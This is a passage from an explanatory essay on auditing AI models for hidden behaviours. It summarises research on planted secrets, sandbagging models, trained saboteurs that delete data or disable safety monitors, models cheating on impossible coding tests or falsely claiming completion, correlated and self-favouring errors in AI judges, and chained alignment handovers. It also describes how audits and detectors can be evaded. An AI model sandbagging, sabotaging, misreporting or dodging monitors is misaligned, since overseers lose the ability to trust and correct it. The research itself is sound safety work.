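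The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and had at most one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another model, which was given the answer, checked whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and tool. The table gives the success rate, averaged over all 56 targets, for some of the 13 combinations they tested.

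| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has started, with automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with prompts written by the investigator | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
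| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful combinations, another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all, and returns the results to the investigator.

The targets' training affected the investigator's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group, where targets learned the behaviour from documents and had milder training against confessing. It found only 22.2% in the hardest group, where targets learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In that group, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than by chatting alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

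The 58.0% success rate therefore overstates how well the best tool works. The tool succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may simply produce another one when it continues plain text. Such documents are unlikely to exist for a secret that a model acquires in ordinary training.

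White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession.

### Why useful evidence doesn't always help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by checking whether each tool's output pointed towards the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the investigator's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

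Tools can help the investigator a lot when they suggest an idea it would not otherwise have had. One target argues against AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the target, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder's most active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government.

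But the investigator often used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue plain text, it never did. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. Writing the prompts automatically removes some of these problems, which may explain why it made such a difference.

Misleading evidence was another problem. Pushing a target's activations towards honesty often made the target admit to faults it didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. The investigator also relied too much on another auditing agent's summaries. After reading them, it questioned the target about a third as often as usual and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

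An investigator can still miss the right hypothesis when the evidence is good. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the supplied tests. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. The summaries of another target described enthusiasm that grew throughout a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

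A decoder or probe with a high score may therefore still be of little use in an audit. The success rates could also improve without better tools. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to narrow the gap.

### False alarms

Every AuditBench target has a hidden behaviour, and the investigator makes ten guesses whatever it finds, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that included harmless models. The auditors were people, but an AI auditor would have the same difficulty avoiding false accusations.

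Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to look suspicious, such as using too many double negatives.

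A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. Random guessing would have got two or three right. The sandbaggers were hard to recognise because they had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers. Probes did better than reading transcripts, but the double negatives also triggered them.

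The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test. However, it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove sandbagging, even if nobody can tell which models were doing it.

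### Audits before release

Anthropic used its investigator and its conversational agent in the audit of Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in 2025. The conversational agent found behaviours that the model's published assessment describes, including a tendency for long conversations to drift into spiritual themes. Anthropic later cited its audits of several Claude models as evidence that the models were unlikely to sabotage the company's work.

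Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether such an audit deserves that trust. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor the model had been asked to repair, but didn't train them to hide the sabotage. They added two harmless versions and used the same settings as in a real audit to run Petri, an agent that turns short instructions into long test conversations. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for a researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits and didn't know which model was which.

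Within two hours, he identified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic at over 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Petri's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

Petri had found the evidence against the other two and had usually flagged it in the individual transcripts. The evidence disappeared when Petri summarised thousands of transcripts. Suppose 20 out of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the others average 3. The overall average is

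(20 × 10 + 2,080 × 3) / 2,100 ≈ 3.07

which looks almost the same as 3. The two harmless versions also behaved worse than the released Sonnet 4.5, which made the averages harder to interpret. Compared with the released model, all three saboteurs would have been obvious.

Rare bad behaviour shouldn't be judged by an average, and reporting the worst transcripts should easily fix this. But a saboteur that recognised the test conversations and behaved well in them would leave no bad transcripts to report. Treutlein and colleagues leave such models, and models trained to hide their sabotage, to future work.

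### Whether planted secrets are a fair test

Planted secrets are useful because researchers know the right answer before the audit starts. An auditor can't improve its score by being persuasive, and researchers don't need another auditor's opinion to mark it. They can also count what the auditor misses, which they couldn't do without planted secrets.

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, which is a weakness of these tests. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft of their paper. They had trained the secret-word and gender models on only a few hundred examples, all related to the secret, and the models' activations became biased towards the secret whatever the input. As a result, the white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations, but they still expect secrets that arise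 in ordinary training to be more spread out in the network, and so harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues give a similar warning about AuditBench, because other research has shown that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's representations.

Planted secrets could also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models learned to underperform directly, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might plan it in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. But such a model might also adapt to attempts to restore its performance, which a password-locked model doesn't do.

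This uncertainty makes an audit that finds nothing hard to interpret. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor detects 22% of them with no false alarms. It catches 22 models and passes 978. Of those 978, 78 still have a hidden behaviour, so passing lowers a model's probability of having one from 10% only to about 8%. If the auditor detected 87%, the probability would fall to about 1.4%. AuditBench reported success rates close to both 22% and 87%, depending on the tool and on how the researchers had trained the target. Nobody knows which rate is closer for a model with a natural secret.

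### Secrets that the experimenters did not plant

Tests on models that already conceal information, without a planted secret, avoid some of these problems. The clearest example is Casademunt and colleagues' study of censored Chinese models. They found that a censored model, when asked, could classify its own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model could. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were similarly accurate and took less compute to run.

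This is encouraging for elicitation, but the test has a selection effect. The researchers favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions they always refused. A fact that a model never revealed could not have been chosen this way, although it would be a better example of a well-kept secret. The facts were also public. The researchers collected them from an uncensored model and had another model check them, and neither step would be possible for something that only the target model had worked out.

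Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for tendencies that ordinary prompts don't reveal. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. If the model already has the tendency, this should be enough to bring it out. They measure

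Share recovered = score when a fraction *p* of the weights can change / score when all of them can

Too small a fraction teaches the model nothing, and too large a fraction teaches the behaviour to any model.

The method separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, although the researchers had chosen the models that showed their planted behaviour most clearly. The researchers then tried it on behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6 sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but an earlier study needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the weights could change, the share recovered was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

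Developers usually train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, and that alone may have made these two behaviours harder to teach. A second experiment has a better comparison. Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and it needed fewer weights to learn to do this than to learn two unusual but harmless behaviours, answering in Greek and filling its replies with references to birds.

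The auditor doesn't need to know which prompts trigger a behaviour, but has to think of the behaviour in order to write examples of it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The method detects what a model is inclined to do, so the vault's owner couldn't use it to find out where the diamond was, though it might reveal that the vault's software was inclined to lie about it.

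## Why checking AI with AI can be circular

In the auditing experiments, researchers could mark the AI investigator's guesses because they had planted the secrets themselves. The vault's owner has no such answer key. If an investigator reports that the predictor is hiding nothing, the owner has to decide whether to believe the investigator, and asking another AI system only moves the question to that system. The objection that this is circular goes as follows:

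1. People cannot judge some of a capable model's answers unaided, so they use an AI checker.
2. The checker's verdicts on those answers are good evidence only if the checker is competent and honest when it judges them.
3. People cannot confirm those verdicts either, or they would not have needed the checker. What they know about the checker comes from easier cases or from other AI systems.
4. Reliability on easier cases does not guarantee reliability on hard ones, and evidence from another AI system raises the same question about that system.
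5. So people have no better reason to trust the checked answers than they had to trust AI systems of this kind to begin with.

This conclusion is too strong. The third premise is false in many cases, because a person who could never have found a flaw can often confirm it once somebody points it out. The fourth premise shows that the evidence about a checker is incomplete, but it can still be useful. Even so, a check can depend on the system it is checking in three ways, which need different remedies.

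The evidence for a checker's honesty may assume that the checker is honest. Suppose developers ask a model to write and run a test of whether models like it are honest, and to summarise the results. A dishonest model could write a test that it would pass. Even an honest model could spoil the test by accident. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI system doing research that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Their analysis sets aside deliberate sabotage and assumes that the model is not scheming, so evidence for that assumption has to come from elsewhere.

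A checker may also have the same blind spots as the model it checks, for example because both learned a common mistake from the same text. Even an honest checker would then approve the error.

Finally, training a model for reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a model's early research reports contain 100 kinds of error, and reviewers can spot 90 of them. Training penalises those 90, so reviewers then find nothing wrong, although the reports still contain the other ten. If some of those ten make a result look more convincing, training will make them more common. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to make mistakes in AI research harder to catch than mistakes in human research. They cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those failures were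 easy to count because any claim of success had to be false. On ordinary research, an AI reviewer would not help much if its own training had rewarded it for agreeing with the same reviewers.

None of this requires any coordination, although capable models might also learn to cover for one another deliberately.

### How similar models' mistakes are

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

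*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If each misses 10% and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1² = 1%. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%

In the first case, the second checker catches 90% of what the first one missed. In the second case, it catches only 45%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards to test whether models make the same mistakes. On one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if their errors were random. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled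 for company.

Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are tempting to everyone and some answer keys contain mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to choose some options over others. It concludes that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share some of their confident errors, but it compared them on only 46 questions, and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant.

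In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

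They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. When the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the judged model, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. This could happen without favouritism, because a judge without an answer key will tend to accept an answer it would have given itself, including a wrong one.

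Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions. Nobody has shown that errors in long research reports are equally similar. But the trend toward more similar errors in more capable models is worrying, because people will rely on AI checkers most when the models are most capable.

### What a panel of judges adds

A natural response is to ask several different models and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, their votes are worth

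*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families. On the main task, which was to say whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

| Task | Independent votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
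|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | About 94% |
| The same, with other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | About 92% |
| Which of two explanations fits | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | About 96% |

Even when all nine judges agreed on the main task, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

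These figures may exaggerate the problem for questions with clear answers. The "correct" label was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Some shared errors may reflect a shared convention for reading such sentences. However, the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

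*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate on a test of legal knowledge than the best single model, at 84.3% compared with 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but someone without an answer key couldn't tell which model that was.

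*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. That applies to people too, but the human figures come from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough.

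Using a different model as the checker does help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They define a checker's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model gets 60% of answers right, and 75% of those the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Maths and logic problems benefited most. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. One possible reason is that the newest models tested often check their work while answering, so the mistakes that remain are those their own checks miss.

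*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports similar evidence. Two reviews by the same model had 52% to 62% of their findings in common, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. A second model does find some things the first doesn't, but if the models also miss the same things, it adds much less than an independent reviewer would.

### Models that favour their own answers

A judge may also prefer its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models could often pick out their own text, and that fine-tuning them to recognise it better also made them favour it more. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This could be favouritism, but a model that writes and judges by the same standards would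 rank its own answer highly even without recognising it.

AI judges can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a certain test. They counted how often 12 judges wrongly marked a failed criterion as met. On the programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this error for its own code as for code by unrelated models. That was by far the largest ratio; Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two judges showed a statistically significant effect. GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, so it probably made very few of these errors on other models' code, which makes a large ratio easier to get. A vote among five judges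 from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Comparing how a model judges its own failures with how it judges other models' failures can be misleading, because a model fails on questions it finds hard, and on those questions it may also be a poor judge of anyone's answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) addressed this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to choose the replacement, it was not favouring itself. On one dataset, a Llama model gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, but only 6.8 percentage points remained after subtracting the probability it gave the replacements. When the researchers repeated four earlier experiments with this correction, about half of the results lost statistical significance.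 They attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertain judging, although the paper's abstract describes that figure differently. Some self-preference remained after the correction, especially in a few models.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) also uses only wrong answers, here to questions about medical images. It hides which model wrote each answer and adjusts for the fact that some models' errors are easier to accept than others'. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models'. The cause might be a familiar style or a shared blind spot.

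Hiding who wrote an answer might stop a judge from favouring its own style, but it wouldn't fix an error that the judge can't see. A model can still sometimes improve its answer by checking its own work. *VeriHarness* (2026) has a model compare several of its own attempts, concentrate on the claims where they differ, and look up sources or repeat calculations. This can expose a mistake without changing the model's weights. But if every attempt makes the same false claim and nobody looks for evidence about it, the mistake remains.

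### Whether checking is easier than doing the work

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people cannot safely delegate work they don't understand. He opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this is what usually happens when someone "tries to outsource some cognitive labor which they could not themselves perform". The expert may misunderstand the client, or may supply something that looks right and hide its faults. He therefore wants people to become better clients by improving their own understanding of alignment.

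One reader objected that this argument would also imply that people can't successfully hire professionals, which they do all the time. But people can often judge the result without understanding the work. A homeowner doesn't have to understand plumbing to see that a leak has stopped. The vault's owner can't do this, because the footage looks the same whether the plan has protected the diamond or left a recording in its place. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar distinction between sciences. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Developers may not get the same chance to correct a mistaken belief that a powerful system is safe, because they could deploy it before discovering the error.

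Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones can train an AI to report the good ones. He imagines a foundation that expects human-level AI in 2050 and trains a model only on its own writings. It is hard to see how that model's output would show the foundation that its forecast had no basis.

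A model can learn to be better than its labels, so this would be false as a general claim. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones across 15 language tasks. The weaker models were 79.2% accurate after training on the tasks, and learning from their answers raised the stronger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The stronger models also correctly answered many questions that their teachers had got wrong. But they gained more when their mistakes differed from their teachers'. Yudkowsky's foundation is a harder case, because its errors are systematic and run through all the training material. A model could do very well by learning to imitate the foundation, just as the vault's reporter could by imitating people.

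Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, is more optimistic. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he considers a model that writes a whole code base with subtle bugs. If a second model points to a possible bug, he says, "I will have a much easier time evaluating whether that is actually a bug". The second model doesn't have to be very reliable. If it reports ten bugs and only three are real, a programmer can check all ten and fix the three real ones.

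*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by Jason Wei, gives other examples of work that is easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but little time to check, and people can quickly see whether a website works even though a team of engineers needs years to build it. But someone can see that the pages load without learning whether an attacker could steal the users' passwords. Checking that code has no security holes may take as much expertise as writing it.

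For other problems, checking a solution is harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. In online discussions with Wentworth, Christiano and others have replied that people can reject a program that is too hard to check and ask for another. That works when an easier version exists, but there might be no plan for the vault that is both simple enough for the owner to follow and good enough to stop a sophisticated thief. Asking repeatedly also makes it more likely that a search will find a plan that only looks simple.

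Much of this disagreement is about different outputs of the same helper. People can confirm a bug it reports without trusting the helper, but when it reports no bugs, they have nothing to confirm and must rely on its honesty and competence. Leike's argument justifies using AI to find faults. It gives much less support to treating a lack of reported faults as proof of safety, where shared blind spots do the most damage.

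In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith proposes starting with the research that is easiest to check. He is most hopeful about automating work that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, which could then help them automate more conceptual work. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that other sciences have similar evaluation problems, so companies will have commercial reasons to solve them. But he warns that mistakes may matter less in those sciences than in alignment, and that solutions might arrive too late.

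### Evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's word

**Formal proofs.** A program can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, so people can rely on a valid proof even if a dishonest AI wrote it. But the proof only establishes the statement as written. An AI might prove that the vault's software never writes to the camera's memory, and the thief could still hold a photograph in front of the lens. Stating formally that "the diamond is safe" would require describing everything that could happen to it, which may be as difficult as the original problem. If an AI writes that statement, people have to check that it means what they want.

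**Experiments with known answers.** Researchers can test a checker on planted errors, or on problems that experts can judge but the people using the checker cannot. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, so that researchers know the results but the model doesn't. A good score is evidence of competence, but it is weaker evidence of honesty if the model can recognise a test. Relying on the score also means assuming that it carries over to questions nobody has answered. When there is outside evidence on the question itself, people can use it directly. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's agreement is likely to be mistaken and sends those claims to be checked against sources.

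Developers might trust an older model because it is too limited to plan an elaborate deception, or because people can judge most of what it does. Bowkis and colleagues think that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people, which often write down their bad intentions or deceive in obvious ways. Developers who use such a model as the checker have less reason to worry about dishonesty but more reason to worry about competence. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A weak checker might therefore reject a good defence of the vault. It could also still accept an error by the stronger model if both had learned that error from the same text.

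**Readings of internal states.** A probe computes its score from a model's activations, so the model doesn't write the score the way it writes an answer. That is why probes could often recover the right answer from the quirky models when the output was wrong. Reading the vault predictor's internal states could likewise reveal a theft missing from all its answers, since, as Christiano and colleagues argue, the predictor has to represent any tampering it foresees.

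That evidence doesn't depend on the model's answers, but it may still depend on AI. Language models wrote the training questions for the LatentQA decoder and the summaries used to first train Anthropic's verbaliser, and they write many of the descriptions of neurons and features. If all these models miss the same kind of tampering, the tools they help build may miss it too, and an AI investigator may then misread what the tools do show. A simple probe trained on human labels avoids most of these problems, but mistakes in the labels can still affect it.

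People can reduce their dependence on the AI that built a tool by testing the tool on facts they planted in a model and hid from both the tool and its builder. If the tool finds those facts, people have evidence that it works without having to trust the builder. But they can plant only facts they already know, so they can't test whether the tool would detect an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

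## Using each generation of AI to align the next

Moving in small steps might spare developers from having to judge a system far beyond their understanding. They would start with an AI system that people can check, have it help them check a slightly more capable one, and repeat. The vault's owner could use this year's software to test next year's, then use next year's to test its replacement.

Bowkis and colleagues describe this plan as a numbered series of agents. People first establish that Agent 0 is not scheming. Agent 0 and human researchers then study Agent 1 and combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment, a calibrated estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. (If estimates are calibrated, about 95% of the models given a 95% probability are not scheming.) If the probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the team that assesses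 Agent 2.

The reasoning resembles mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for zero and then showing that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. The plan has the same two parts:

- **Starting point.** Agent 0 is not scheming.
- **Step.** If Agent *N* is not scheming, it can help people assess Agent *N* + 1 correctly, so developers will deploy Agent *N* + 1 only if it is not scheming either.

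The step is plausible if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last. But an honest agent may still do bad research, and people may be unable to tell. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want each assessment to also include the probability that people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to continue the series.

### From a research assistant to a full handover

Jan Leike proposed the plan in 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. The "product" is an AI system with just enough alignment and capability to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Leike argued that it wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also wouldn't have to disclose everything it knew, as long as it sometimes said something useful. Partial disclosure may be enough for suggesting experiments,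 but not for assessing a successor, because one withheld fact could reverse the conclusion.

A commenter replied that delegating alignment can fail in many ways, and that getting good research out of early AI systems is about as important as doing the research oneself. OpenAI nevertheless adopted Leike's idea as its goal in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). In 2023, it formed a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to pursue that goal. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, and finish within four years.

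Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets three conditions for doing this safely. Developers have to be able to evaluate the research, including the parts they can't check by experiment or formal proof. They also have to prevent scheming, or get good research even from AI that schemes, and provide enough time, data, computing power and staff.

The first two conditions are connected, because people judge work partly by what they know about its source. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi because an ordinary person would struggle to invent it. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a model isn't scheming only has to catch honest mistakes.

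Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) asks when developers could stop relying on human oversight altogether. He answers that the AI agents must be more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters to the task, and at least as trustworthy until the task is finished. Developers could test capability by removing a year of safety research from the training data and seeing whether the agents rediscover it. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish. His main argument that agents would stay trustworthy is that those that start out safe, and aren't pretending, will try to remain safe. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends deferring only to systems slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety work.

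Developers can't directly test the behaviour that matters most, because they can't give a model a real opportunity to seize power just to see whether it would refuse. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes". Every condition for trusting a model therefore depends on inference from safer situations.

### How the risk accumulates

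Suppose that developers make ten handovers, and that each has a 95% chance of being sound. If the handovers are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For a 95% chance of completing all ten handovers safely, developers would need each one to be about 99.5% reliable. Multiplying the probabilities does not require the handovers to be independent if 95% is the chance that each is sound given that all the earlier ones were. If the failures share a cause, such as a flaw in a test that every generation uses, the chance that all ten are sound could be higher than 60%, but that one flaw could spoil every assessment.

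A failure at one handover also makes later checks less reliable. If Agent 3 is scheming, it can write a reassuring assessment of Agent 4 or help make Agent 4 a schemer. If each handover has a 5% risk of failure, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of the first nine has failed (1 − 0.95⁹). A favorable assessment at the tenth handover can't be much more convincing than the chain of agents that produced it, unless people also have evidence that doesn't depend on those agents.

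Clymer hopes that later agents will correct small errors instead of passing them on. In the discussion of his post, he imagines a model that simulates Yudkowsky working for three months and then helps create one that simulates six months of his work, then twelve, and so on. Each simulation has to check only a small change. If the simulations' reasoning or goals began to drift, a varied population of them might notice and correct one another's faults.

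One commenter objected that ten people can't always do in three months what one person does in six, because some work has to happen in sequence. The commenter also pointed out that a combination of safe parts isn't necessarily safe. Clymer conceded that his example was probably an inefficient way to build a more capable system, but said he meant it to illustrate how trust could carry over. Yudkowsky objected that the first simulation would become dangerous if it were good enough to imitate him. Clymer agreed that this might happen by default, and said that preventing it was most of the work left for people.

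If developers catch an early agent planning to deceive them, training against the detector may only teach the agent to evade it, as with any probe. Another participant suggested keeping the detector out of the training loss and using it to choose between training methods, so that the agent has much less opportunity to adapt to it. This is probably safer, but developers who try enough methods may still select one whose agent happens to fool the detector, and they would have trouble telling that apart from success.

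### Misleading assessments without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in May 2026 that the plan could fail even if none of the agents schemes, because everyone could act in good faith and still produce an assessment that is confident but wrong. They set aside cases where researchers know they have found no way to align the next agent, since the researchers could then decide not to deploy it.

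They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they reliably recognise one. In a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, people's judgements are systematically wrong, so training on them teaches the AI the errors too. Two tasks of this kind are essential to a safety assessment.

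Researchers can't test the dangerous case directly, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, probes and model organisms. Somebody then has to decide how much the results reveal about the real model. On AuditBench, for example, detection rates depended heavily on how researchers had planted the secret, and deciding which rate applies to a secret that arose naturally is a fuzzy judgement.

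Suppose Agent *N* writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If they all assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, a mistake in that theory undermines all ten. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal such connections. For example, if two coins are tossed, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of these facts determine the third. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

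People make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI research may be harder to spot:

- **Training for approval.** Training has already removed the errors that reviewers can spot.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** AI agents can go wrong in ways that people wouldn't. Besides giving a test away through a file name, an agent might do so through subtle clues to who wrote it, which no reviewer would think to check.
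- **Correlated work.** Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share errors.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more research than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and leaves more connections to track.
- **Arguments people can't follow.** A solution for a very capable system might depend on concepts that people don't have, much as the vault predictor's might.

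These problems may grow as agents take over more of the work. People currently choose most of the measures of success. If agents start inventing them, a flaw in one measure will carry over into all the research that tries to improve results on it.

Developers could train agents to do these tasks well, but human approval is an unreliable reward for this training. They could instead train agents on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the agents learn to design better tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, an agent could predict their results perfectly without learning anything about honesty. Debate and similar methods could improve the reward, but they can't yet do so for tasks that involve combining correlated evidence.

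Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. The agent's score would depend on how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People would have less to read and fewer connections to track. But the score rewards agreement with the original research, so if ten papers shared a mistake, the condensed version might repeat it.

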